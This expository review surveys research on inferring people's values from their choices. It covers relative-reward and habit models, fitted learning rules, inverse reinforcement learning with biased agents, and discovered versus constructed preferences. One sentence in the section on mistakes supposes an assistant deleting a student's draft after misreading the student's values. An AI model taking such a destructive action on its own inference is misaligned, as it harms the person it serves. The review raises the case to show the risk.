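### An observer who ignores the setting

Suppose someone at a film festival can watch a thriller worth 10 to them or a documentary worth 2. Later, at a hotel, they can watch a quiz show worth 1 or a soap opera worth 0.2. After many visits to both places, they are at home and can watch either the documentary or the quiz show.

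Molinaro and Collins give a formula for relative reward that rescales each result to the range available in its setting:

relative reward = (r − lowest in the setting) / (highest in the setting − lowest in the setting)

The thriller and the quiz show each get a relative reward of 1, and the documentary and the soap opera get 0. Dividing the absolute rewards by 10 puts them on a similar scale. At ω = 0.5, the person stores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 for the quiz show and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the documentary. At β = 5, they choose the quiz show 90% of the time. If they had stored only absolute rewards, they would have chosen it 38% of the time.

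Suppose an observer has seen the person choose between every pair of programmes so often that it knows the choice probabilities exactly. It also knows β and that the soap opera is worth 0.2. The table shows the values it infers for the other programmes if it has no model of context, if it uses the right ω, and if it uses an ω that is slightly too low.

| Programme | True value | Stored value | Inferred, ignoring context | Inferred, ω = 0.5 | Inferred, ω = 0.4 |
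|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 10 | 1.00 | 10.1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Documentary | 2 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Quiz show | 1 | 0.55 | 5.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Soap opera | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without a model of context, the observer concludes that the quiz show is worth five times as much as the documentary. More data of the same kind would not help, because the person does choose this way. The right model lets the observer subtract the relative part and recover all the values.

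The correction is sensitive to the assumed ω, though. An observer that assumes ω = 0.4 still ranks the quiz show above the documentary, while one that assumes ω = 0.6 infers a value of −1.3 for the quiz show, meaning that the person dislikes it. Judging by the standard error that Bavard and colleagues report, the fitted weights of individual participants had a standard deviation of about 0.4. Some of that spread is fitting error, but it suggests that an average ω from the laboratory could be badly wrong for a particular person. If ω is 1, the settled choices carry no information about the absolute values, and the observer can recover only which programme was better in each place.

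Early choices may be more useful for inferring values. Bavard and colleagues found that a model with only absolute rewards predicted people's first 40 choices in each learning session better than a model with only relative rewards, but the relative model predicted the last 40 better. The observer also needs to know which alternatives were available when the person formed each opinion. A film service, for example, won't know what else was showing at a festival where the person saw a film.

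New experience can correct a mistaken preference, but slowly. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017), people choosing between two options with identical reward histories preferred the one that had previously appeared beside a worse alternative. Within several trials of choosing in a new setting and seeing the results, they began to learn which options were better. Late in the experiment, they still had a subtle preference for options that had once compared well with their alternatives.

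### When doing well is part of the reward

The calculation above treats the relative part as a distortion to remove. Molinaro and Collins propose that people may instead find it rewarding to reach a goal, such as picking the best option available. In their model, the relative term is 1 if the person reached the goal and 0 if they didn't, whatever the range of rewards.

They designed an experiment to tell the two accounts apart. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. In the first set, the middle symbol often appeared with only the worst one, so choosing it was a success. In the second, it often appeared with only the best one. Both sets had the same full range, so rescaling to that range predicts no preference between the two middle symbols. But people chose the one from the first set 76% of the time, and estimated its value at 56 points on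 average, compared with 39 for the other.

Two further experiments, with 55 and 50 people, gave the same result. In one of them, the unavailable symbol and its result stayed on the screen to encourage people to treat all three symbols as one setting. These results are good evidence for the goal account in that task. The older data are mixed, since the goal model fitted the 2021 data better but rescaling fitted the 2018 data slightly better.

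In the festival example, both accounts assign the same stored values and the person makes the same choices, but the accounts differ on how much the person got out of each evening. If the relative part is a distortion, the documentary at the festival was worth twice as much as the quiz show at the hotel. If success is itself rewarding, the quiz show was worth 0.55 and the documentary only 0.10, because the person knew they were missing the thriller. An assistant deciding where to send them next would give opposite advice in the two cases.

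At home, the advice is the same. The documentary is now the better of the two programmes, so choosing it would be both a success and more enjoyable. The person's mistake is to let the memory of an earlier success influence this choice.

### Working memory and habit

Models with unequal learning rates or relative values still assume that the learner tracks reward. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people track reward at all in some of the standard tasks. Collins analysed seven datasets covering 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, with two to six pictures to learn at once. The feedback was always truthful.

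Each picture has two wrong keys. Someone who learns from reward should avoid a key that has already failed, so their mistakes should usually be with the wrong key they have tried less often. People did this when there were few pictures. In four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, their mistakes appeared unrelated to which key had failed before. In two datasets, people late in learning a large set chose the wrong key they had already chosen more often.

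No combination of working memory and ordinary reward learning that Collins tried could reproduce this pattern. The model that fitted best combines two other processes:

- Working memory stores the latest result for each picture at once, but it has limited room and fades quickly.
- A habit process strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key, whether or not it was correct.

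In simulations, the habit process alone performs no better than chance. But when working memory steers the person towards good choices, habit strengthens those choices, and the result looks like reward learning. A seventh dataset, in which feedback was sometimes misleading, also favoured this model. Collins doesn't rule out that reward learning contributes. A model with all three processes fitted less well but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and other tasks may depend more on reward.

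Habit is a serious problem for an observer because it can make people return to things they didn't enjoy. Suppose a film service shows comedies first for a week, and a viewer plays five of them and dislikes them all. If the habit's strength starts at 0 and each choice closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, it reaches 0.67. At β = 3, habit alone would then make the viewer choose another comedy over a thriller 88% of the time, if they had no habit of watching thrillers. Giles and Chan's observer, which assumes Q-learning, would take each return as a sign that the viewer had liked the previous comedy.

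Memory of the bad evenings would work against the habit, most effectively when the person has little else to remember. If Collins's model holds outside the laboratory, an observer should therefore give more weight to how someone responds soon after an experience and while keeping track of only a few options.

### Letting the data choose the rule

In all these studies, researchers proposed a rule and tested it. Another approach is to fit a model flexible enough to learn the rule from the data, such as a recurrent neural network. The network keeps a set of numbers, which it updates after each choice using what the person chose and received. It then uses them to give a probability for every option on the next choice. Training adjusts how the network updates these numbers until it predicts people's choices well.

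A large network of this kind is hard to interpret. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks that often had just one to four units, and these predicted individual behaviour better than classical models across six tasks and eight datasets from animals and humans. With so few units, the researchers could plot how a network's internal state changed after each reward. They found, for example, that learning rates depended on the current state, whereas the textbook rule uses a fixed rate. By drawing on data from many participants, they could fit an individual's behaviour from a few hundred choices, though someone choosing one film an evening would need most of a year to make that many.

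A language model can also write the rule as a short computer program. Castro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, but their programs predicted behaviour less well than neural networks. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) closed most of that gap in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. Their system, DataDIVER, has a language model repeatedly edit programs and keeps those that predict choices best. It then simplifies them, allowing only a limited loss of accuracy.

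In one of their five datasets, people chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The best programs gave people's actual choices a typical probability 5.8 percentage points higher than the best hand-written model did, and 0.9 percentage points lower than the best neural networks did.

The simplified programs contained an unexpected rule. When someone chooses an option, its latest reward entirely replaces their old estimate of it, while their estimates of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards. A high reward therefore makes them more likely to repeat the choice immediately afterwards, but more likely to switch later, because it has raised their estimates of the other options. Kasenberg and colleagues checked for this pattern in the data and found it.

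An observer who assumes the wrong learning rule could therefore get the direction of someone's preferences wrong. Suppose a person picks an option, loves the result, picks it again, gets something ordinary and then switches. Under Q-learning, the switch is evidence that they didn't love the first result, because loving it would have made them more likely to stay, whereas under the discovered rule it would have made them more likely to switch. People may not treat their own stable tastes this way, because the payoffs in this task changed over time, which made it sensible to forget old results.

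Centaur is the most general of these models. Binz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained an existing language model, Llama, on written transcripts of psychology experiments from 90% of the participants, then tested it on the rest. Centaur gave the new participants' responses a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training.

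Critics of Centaur object that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. Kasenberg and colleagues similarly argue that a black-box model's accuracy suggests that better explanations exist but doesn't provide them. Centaur poses a more specific difficulty for an observer inferring values, because it can predict which option a person will choose next but has no separate quantity that represents how much the person values each one.

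### Predicting choices and estimating values

More accurate prediction doesn't guarantee better estimates of values, as a comparison by Bavard and colleagues shows. They tested the relative-reward model against one in which people have fixed values but care less about a large prize than its size would suggest. During learning, the two models fitted almost equally well, with BICs of 180.5 and 180.2 (lower is better), even though €1 has the same value to a person in every setting in the fixed-value model but not in the relative-reward model. The models clearly differed in fit only on the final test, where people met the symbols in new combinations. The BICs there were 106.9 for relative rewards and 117.9 for fixed values.

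An observer that had watched only the learning phase would have had no good reason to prefer either account, so new combinations of familiar options are more informative than further choices in the same setting. Even new combinations did not distinguish rescaling from the reward of success in the 2018 data, and there are formal limits on separating a person's rule from their reward.

A more accurate learning rule can still help. An observer could replace Q-learning in Giles and Chan's method with a fitted network or program, and the discovered rule for switching shows how much difference this could make. But the new model helps directly only if it better describes how people respond to rewards. If it predicts better only because it captures people's tendency to press the same key twice, it gives no direct information about what they enjoy, although it may stop the observer from mistaking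 repetition for enjoyment.

As in the auction experiments, participants may have cared about more than points or money. If some wanted to be right or to finish quickly, the fitted learning rule would wrongly include the effects of those goals. A film service that used the rule would carry over that error, and it would also have to decide how many points a good film is worth.

Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, researchers could test more directly whether the models that predict best also estimate value best, at least when the value is a number of points. They could hide the points from each fitted model, as Nisan and Noti hid the bidders' values, and check which model recovers the points best from new people's choices.

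## Telling mistakes from values

When an experimenter rewards people with points, a choice that loses points is a mistake, provided those people care only about points. A film service has no such standard. A viewer who keeps playing comedies may like them, or may wrongly expect to like them. The more kinds of mistake the service allows for, the more tastes are consistent with the same viewing history, and if it allowed for every possible mistake, any taste would be consistent with it.

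### Fixing the form of the mistake

Most methods avoid this problem by deciding in advance which mistakes people can make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that makes people change their minds. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is worth only $55, so they take the $100.

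In the paper's main example, someone goes out to eat in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. They skip the nearer doughnut shop and set off for the café, but the shortest route passes the other doughnut shop, and they stop there instead. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who simply preferred the café would have kept walking.

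Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to this person and the café 18, with k = 1. The doughnut shops are four and five steps away and the café is seven. At the start, the café's discounted value is 18/8 = 2.25 and the nearer doughnut shop's is 10/5 = 2, so they head for the café. One step from the second doughnut shop, the discounted values are 10/2 = 5 for doughnuts and 18/4 = 4.5 for the café, so they stop for doughnuts. If the café were worth less than 16 to them, they would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 20, they would have continued to the café. An observer who knew k could therefore infer a lot about how much they like the café from the fact that they set out for it but stopped for doughnuts.

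This person doesn't foresee their change of mind, so Evans and colleagues call them naive. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. The observer isn't told which type the person is. It starts with a prior over the person's type, tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and updates all of them together by Bayes' rule.

In one test, the observer saw three walks, two that ended at a doughnut shop and one that took the long route to a café. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. When its model left out hyperbolic discounting, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the visit to the café as a slip. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. That is close to the observer's 59%, but it is weak evidence of agreement, because if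 all 50 people had guessed at random, at least as many would have chosen the café about a third of the time.

People's explanations are better evidence. The researchers told 120 people that the walker knew the neighbourhood, and showed them earlier trips to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the stop at the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the long route. Participants who had no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge more often suggested an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open. For both walks, the model's three most likely explanations were the same as the participants'.

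The model's inferences about simple behaviour are therefore much like people's. Because the researchers made up the walks, the comparison can't show whether either set of inferences is correct.

Assuming the wrong kind of mistake can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work. An observer that considered impatience the only possible mistake might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant that trusted this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

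### Wrong beliefs about how things move

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer what a person believes their actions will do. They assume the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs, and search for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. The observer has to know what the person is trying to achieve and watch them pursue several different goals. If there were only one goal, a belief that every action leads straight to it would explain anything the person did.

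Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Unassisted players often crashed. The observer compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. An assistant then used this slower model to replace the player's actions with ones that would move the spacecraft as the player seemed to expect.

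Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. With it, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that a model of someone's wrong beliefs can be useful, but weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. The assistant reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could also help a player whose only problem was slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because that takes less effort.

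The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed. This suits someone who has practised with a system and still finds it confusing, but a learner's beliefs could change considerably over 45 rounds.

In simulations with users who were wrong about what each button did, Reddy and colleagues first inferred the users' beliefs from tasks with known goals, then used those beliefs to recover unknown rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

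### Explanations that fit any behaviour

Inferring mistakes and values together is hard in general because an observer sees only a person's policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns the person's reward into a policy, including all of their skill, false beliefs and biases.

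Suppose a viewer always plays a comedy on weeknights and a thriller at weekends. They would enjoy a thriller more on any night, but wrongly believe that watching one on a weeknight would keep them awake. The table shows this explanation and four others that fit the same behaviour. Each pair of numbers gives the rewards for a comedy and a thriller, in that order.

| Explanation | Weeknight | Weekend | What a service should play |
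|---|---|---|---|
| True: false belief about sleep | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | Thrillers every night |
| Indifferent: would do this whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: always picks the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | What the viewer plays now |
| Anti-greedy: always picks the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The opposite of what they play now |
| Reversed: same false belief, but aims for the worst result | −0.5, −1 | −0.5, −1 | Comedies every night |

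All five explanations predict the same film every night, so observing the person for longer can't distinguish them. Observing someone in a different environment can reduce the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it doesn't help here, because a planner can specify behaviour for every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's one-line proof is that, for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

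Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the true planner on the true reward produces the policy, so a program for the true pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, which they call degenerate, need only the policy and a few extra lines. With K for program length and c₁ and c₂ for small constants,

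K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + c₁ ≤ K(true pair) + c₁ + c₂

A degenerate pair is therefore never much more complex than the true one. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs. These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic steps briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

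The proof does not show whether the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because it has to specify the exact size of each human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the true planner would have to include that difference. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. If the true pair took 20 more bits than a degenerate one, it would start out about a million times less likely, and no behaviour could offset that disadvantage.

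### What watching someone learn adds

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's policy perfectly. They note that a state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy can specify what the person would do after any history. Their argument therefore also covers learners, with a learning rule in place of the fixed planner. Suppose a viewer plays comedies for ten evenings and then switches to thrillers. The viewer may have learned that they like thrillers more. They may also have followed a routine unrelated to enjoyment, wanted exactly ten comedies, or hated every film they chose.

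The reversed explanation is easy to construct for Giles and Chan's learners. In their fruit example, after B produces an apple, someone who likes apples and has β = 1 picks B again 73% of the time. So does someone who dislikes apples and has β = −1, which makes them favour whatever they expect to enjoy least. If both use Q-learning and start with estimates of zero, their choice probabilities will stay the same as each other's whatever fruit they get.

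An observer can learn more from a change in behaviour after limiting the possible explanations. For example, if the observer assumes that a film's value to a viewer stays the same from one evening to the next, a switch from comedies to thrillers rules out the greedy explanation, which is that the viewer chose what they liked most every evening. This conclusion depends on the assumption of fixed values, which the viewer's choices can't confirm.

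An observer who watches someone learn can also tell strong feelings from overreaction, if the observer knows the general form of the learning rule. Suppose two viewers begin with an estimate of zero for thrillers and know that a documentary is worth zero. A bad thriller is worth −1 to one viewer, whose learning rate is 0.8, and −8 to the other, whose learning rate is 0.1.

| | Worth −1, learning rate 0.8 | Worth −8, learning rate 0.1 |
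|---|---|---|
| Estimate after one bad thriller | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Chance of choosing a thriller next (β = 1) | 31% | 31% |
| Estimate after a second bad thriller | −0.96 | −1.52 |
| Chance of choosing a thriller next (β = 1) | 28% | 18% |

After one bad thriller, the choices depend only on the reward multiplied by the learning rate, so the viewers behave identically. After a second bad thriller, the observer can begin to tell the viewers apart, but would need many such choices to be confident.

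A short learning rule and a fixed set of tastes can describe years of changing choices very compactly, so favouring simple explanations helps an observer find a good description of a learner's behaviour. It still doesn't help the observer split that description into mistakes and values, because someone could copy the entire program, tastes included, into the routine of a viewer who doesn't care what they watch, and it would be hardly any longer.

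### Learning the biases from known rewards

One way around the problem is to first watch people do tasks where the observer knows what they want. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares were rewarding or harmful. One kind planned optimally, and the others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each kind was simulated with and without random slips, for a total of twelve.

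Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how each kind of person planned. The observer then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 new examples. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it.

| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
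| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. This method recovered almost nothing about people's values, yet it predicted their actions best. It correctly predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions in new grids, compared with 62% for the method that learned from known rewards. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that an observer has understood someone's values. Starting from an optimal planner solved most of the problem because it built in the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

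The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For the optimal person, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. But in their full results, the exact calculation did better for all six kinds of person who made no random slips and worse for five of the six kinds who did. It averaged 71.9% over all twelve, below the network's 89.5%.

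An observer could estimate a person's learning rule from a laboratory task that pays them for points, then apply that rule to their choice of films. This works only if people learn about films the same way they learn about points. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

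Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. Shah and colleagues' optimal starting point is one such assumption. Even the requirement that β is positive is one, and it rules out the person who dislikes apples and seeks them out.

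Recent work on estimating rewards and rationality together relies on such assumptions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players choose by the Boltzmann formula, and the observer doesn't know β. As with a single person, raising the rewards and lowering β can leave the choices unchanged, so the observer can't tell careful players with little at stake from careless players with a lot at stake.

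Virk and colleagues resolve this by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. They proved that the observer can then recover both the rewards and β, provided that the players don't choose uniformly at random and their choices contain enough information about each feature of the reward. Four times as much data halves the error. If the assumed size is wrong, the observer can still infer the relative importance of each feature. That is enough to choose a film for one viewer, but not to decide which of two viewers cares more about the choice. The method also assumes that all mistakes are random.

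An observer might learn more by looking at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want to win money and expect to because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. These opposite goals lead to the same action. We could tell which goal she had if we could see whether she based her decision on her cards or on Bob's confidence. But we would also need to know what each part of her reasoning referred to, which is very hard to read from a brain.

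Asking the viewer is easier. A viewer who says they hated a film gives evidence against the idea that they seek out films they hate, assuming people usually answer honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that what people say about their values can depend on the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. People who are still learning can also report only what they currently believe. A viewer who gave up on thrillers after one bad film may sincerely say they dislike thrillers. Their report on a film they have just watched is more useful than their opinion of a genre they have barely tried.

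The observer can also accept that several rewards are possible and look for an action that is good under all of them, but this fails if the observer makes no assumptions. Suppose comedies and thrillers could each be worth anything from −1 to 1. A service that always plays thrillers could lose the viewer 2 every evening. Choosing between them by coin toss limits the average loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result. For any policy, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the largest loss possible for any policy and reward.

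A narrower range can be enough to act on. In the earlier example of the film festival and the hotel, a small change in the assumed weight on relative reward changed whether the viewer seemed to like or dislike the quiz show, but the thriller's inferred value stayed close to 10. A service unsure of the weight could confidently recommend the thriller and ask the viewer about the quiz show.

### How accurate the model has to be

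Skalse and Abate point out that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, so in practice it matters how much error an observer can tolerate. Chan, Critch and Dragan's results are fairly encouraging. Their simulated driving task had four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, and the observer knew this, the probability rose to 50%.

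The observer didn't always need to know the exact kind of bias. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply. An observer that confused these two forms of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed people's mistakes were random. Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though this would help only if the robot had a precise model of the bias.

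Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives less encouraging results on which errors an observer can make and still be certain of a good answer, given unlimited data. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, it will infer a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the person chooses the best actions most often in every state. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the rationality parameter β. If the observer instead assumes the person is optimal, any error in that assumption removes the guarantee.

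Many learners fail even the more lenient condition. For example, a viewer who has given up on the genre they would like most chooses it least often, so the usual model does not guarantee that the observer will identify it.

Skalse and Abate also show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, none of the standard models can guarantee that it will identify the best policies correctly. Suppose the finale of a series is worth 5 to a viewer and is ten evenings away. If the viewer's discount factor is γ = 0.9 per evening, the finale is worth 1.74 to them now. An observer that assumes γ = 0.95 would infer from the same choices that the finale is worth only 2.9. If the finale and a film worth 4 were both available tonight, the observer would recommend the film, although the viewer would enjoy the finale more.

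Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large such errors can be. Their measure of the difference between two rewards is zero when both rank all policies the same way, and it never exceeds 1. They can't just subtract one reward from the other, because doubling a reward changes all its numbers but no decisions, and two rewards with very small numbers can be almost equal and still rank every policy in opposite orders. Mild modelling errors can lead to the errors in the inferred reward mentioned earlier, which are very large by this measure.

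The two groups reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Chan, Critch and Dragan measured average performance with a short list of candidate rewards, which limited how wrong the observer could be. Skalse and Abate looked for guarantees that hold for every possible reward. They note that some of their negative results may not apply when the observer can rule out some rewards in advance. Knowing what people are likely to value can therefore partly make up for an imperfect model of their mistakes.

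## Preferences that are discovered and preferences that change

Nearly all the methods so far assume that what a person values stays fixed while their knowledge or behaviour changes. When a viewer switches from comedies to thrillers, an observer using one of these methods infers that the viewer has learned something about thrillers. But the viewer's taste may have changed instead. The observer often can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and the answer affects what a film service should do next.

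### Two viewers who make the same choices

Suppose Nina and Omar each choose between a comedy and a thriller every evening. A comedy is always worth 2 to either of them.

Nina has a fixed taste and growing knowledge. Every thriller is worth 4 to her, but she begins by expecting 0, and each one she watches moves her estimate a fifth of the way to 4. Omar has a moving taste and always knows what it is. His first thriller is worth 0 to him. Each one he watches gets him more used to the genre and moves his enjoyment of the next one a fifth of the way to 4. After n thrillers, Nina's estimate and Omar's enjoyment are both

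4 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

If Nina and Omar both choose according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, each picks a thriller 12% of the time at first, 67% after five thrillers and 83% after ten. Any sequence of choices is equally likely from either of them, so an observer could never tell which one it was watching, however many choices it saw.

But the first five thrillers are worth 20 in total to Nina and only 6.6 to Omar, while five comedies would have been worth 10 to either of them. Compared with playing comedies, a service that played thrillers for the first five evenings would leave Nina better off by 10 and Omar worse off by 3.4.

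In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) call cases like Nina's "preference discovery" and cases like Omar's "acquired taste." They distinguish both from habit, in which past repetition makes an activity easier to repeat without making it more enjoyable. People may also take up an activity for its results. Someone who has come to love the taste of coffee should be happy to drink good decaf alone, unlike someone who drinks coffee for the caffeine or the company. They suggest imagining a magic button that delivers the result without the activity, and a person who would press it hasn't acquired a taste for the activity.

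### Observations that would separate them

An observer who sees more than choices has a better chance of telling Nina from Omar:

| Observation | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rating of the first thriller | 4 | 0 |
| Chance of choosing another thriller after a terrible one, if both stood at 2 | 40% | 60% |
| A trusted friend promises that they would love thrillers | Starts choosing them at once | Carries on as before |
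| Thrillers return after a year's absence | Chooses them as often as before | May have lost the taste |

In the second row, the terrible thriller is worth 0 to Nina, so her estimate falls from 2 to 1.6. Omar is now more used to the genre, so his taste rises to 2.4 even though he had a bad evening.

None of these tests is conclusive. Bad experiences can change tastes as well as estimates. Chapman and Gneezy give the example of people who avoid a flavour for years after it made them ill. A friend's enthusiasm may change what someone enjoys, and Nina may forget what she learned during the year without thrillers. The speed of the change is also an unreliable guide. People often discover a preference in one try and need many to acquire a taste, but a novice skier may need weeks of lessons to find out whether they like skiing.

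Bringing back familiar options is a more direct test. Suppose a viewer knows both westerns and comedies well and nearly always chooses comedies. The service drops both genres for a year, and when it brings them back, the viewer nearly always chooses westerns. The viewer had little left to learn about either genre, so a change of taste is a more likely explanation than learning.

The things people give up to experiment can also be informative. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) models a person who learns how much they like something by consuming it, and who chooses both what to have now and a menu to choose from later. Cooke proved that preferences among these combinations are enough to identify the tastes the person considers possible and how they learn. For example, a viewer who will watch a thriller they may not enjoy tonight only if more thrillers will be available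 tomorrow is probably trying to find out how much they like thrillers.

### The case for discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott held that people have stable, coherent preferences that their choices don't always reveal. In his view, biases may affect people's choices in an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience and incentive their choices come to reflect those preferences.

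Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) tested what choices would look like if this were true in *Preference Discovery*. They gave 646 people fixed but hidden values for ten invented fruits, between 50 and 80 points each. Participants could also buy bread, which they knew was worth 65 points. They began with a guess at each fruit's value that could be wrong by up to 25 or 49 points, and buying one unit revealed the true value. They shopped for 10 or 20 rounds and earned money for their points.

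People's tastes were fixed throughout, but an observer might have thought they were changing and then settling down, because people often contradicted their earlier choices and did so less and less after the first few rounds. Some contradictions did not come from learning. In 21% of all choices, people picked something they had already tried over an available alternative they knew was worth more.

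Choices also became stable before people had finished learning. Among those who played 20 rounds, 75% tried no new fruit in the last five, but only half had tried every fruit by the end. They underestimated the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average. People tend to try a fruit they overrate, and so correct the error, but they avoid one they underrate. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same economists, shows mathematically that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences.

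An observer therefore shouldn't treat stable behaviour as a sign that someone knows what they like. But the experiment can't show whether real tastes are fixed, because the researchers fixed the tastes used in it.

### The case for constructed preferences

In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue that people often form a preference when asked for it, using whatever cues are available, rather than already having one to discover. Different ways of asking can then produce different preferences.

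In an article with the same title, Slovic describes an experiment that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between pairs of bets like this one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet:

- The safer bet has an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet has a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

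Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one. An observer would infer opposite preferences from these people's choices and from their prices.

Plott himself had tried to make these preference reversals disappear. In 1979 he and David Grether listed 13 possible objections to the psychologists' experiments and designed new experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later work traced most reversals to people asking too high a price for the bet with the large prize. Naming a price in money seems to draw attention to the money that a bet could win. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

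Plott's hypothesis predicts that reversals fade with experience, and some evidence supports this. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had people state prices in repeated auctions. After five rounds, their bids were generally consistent with their choices.

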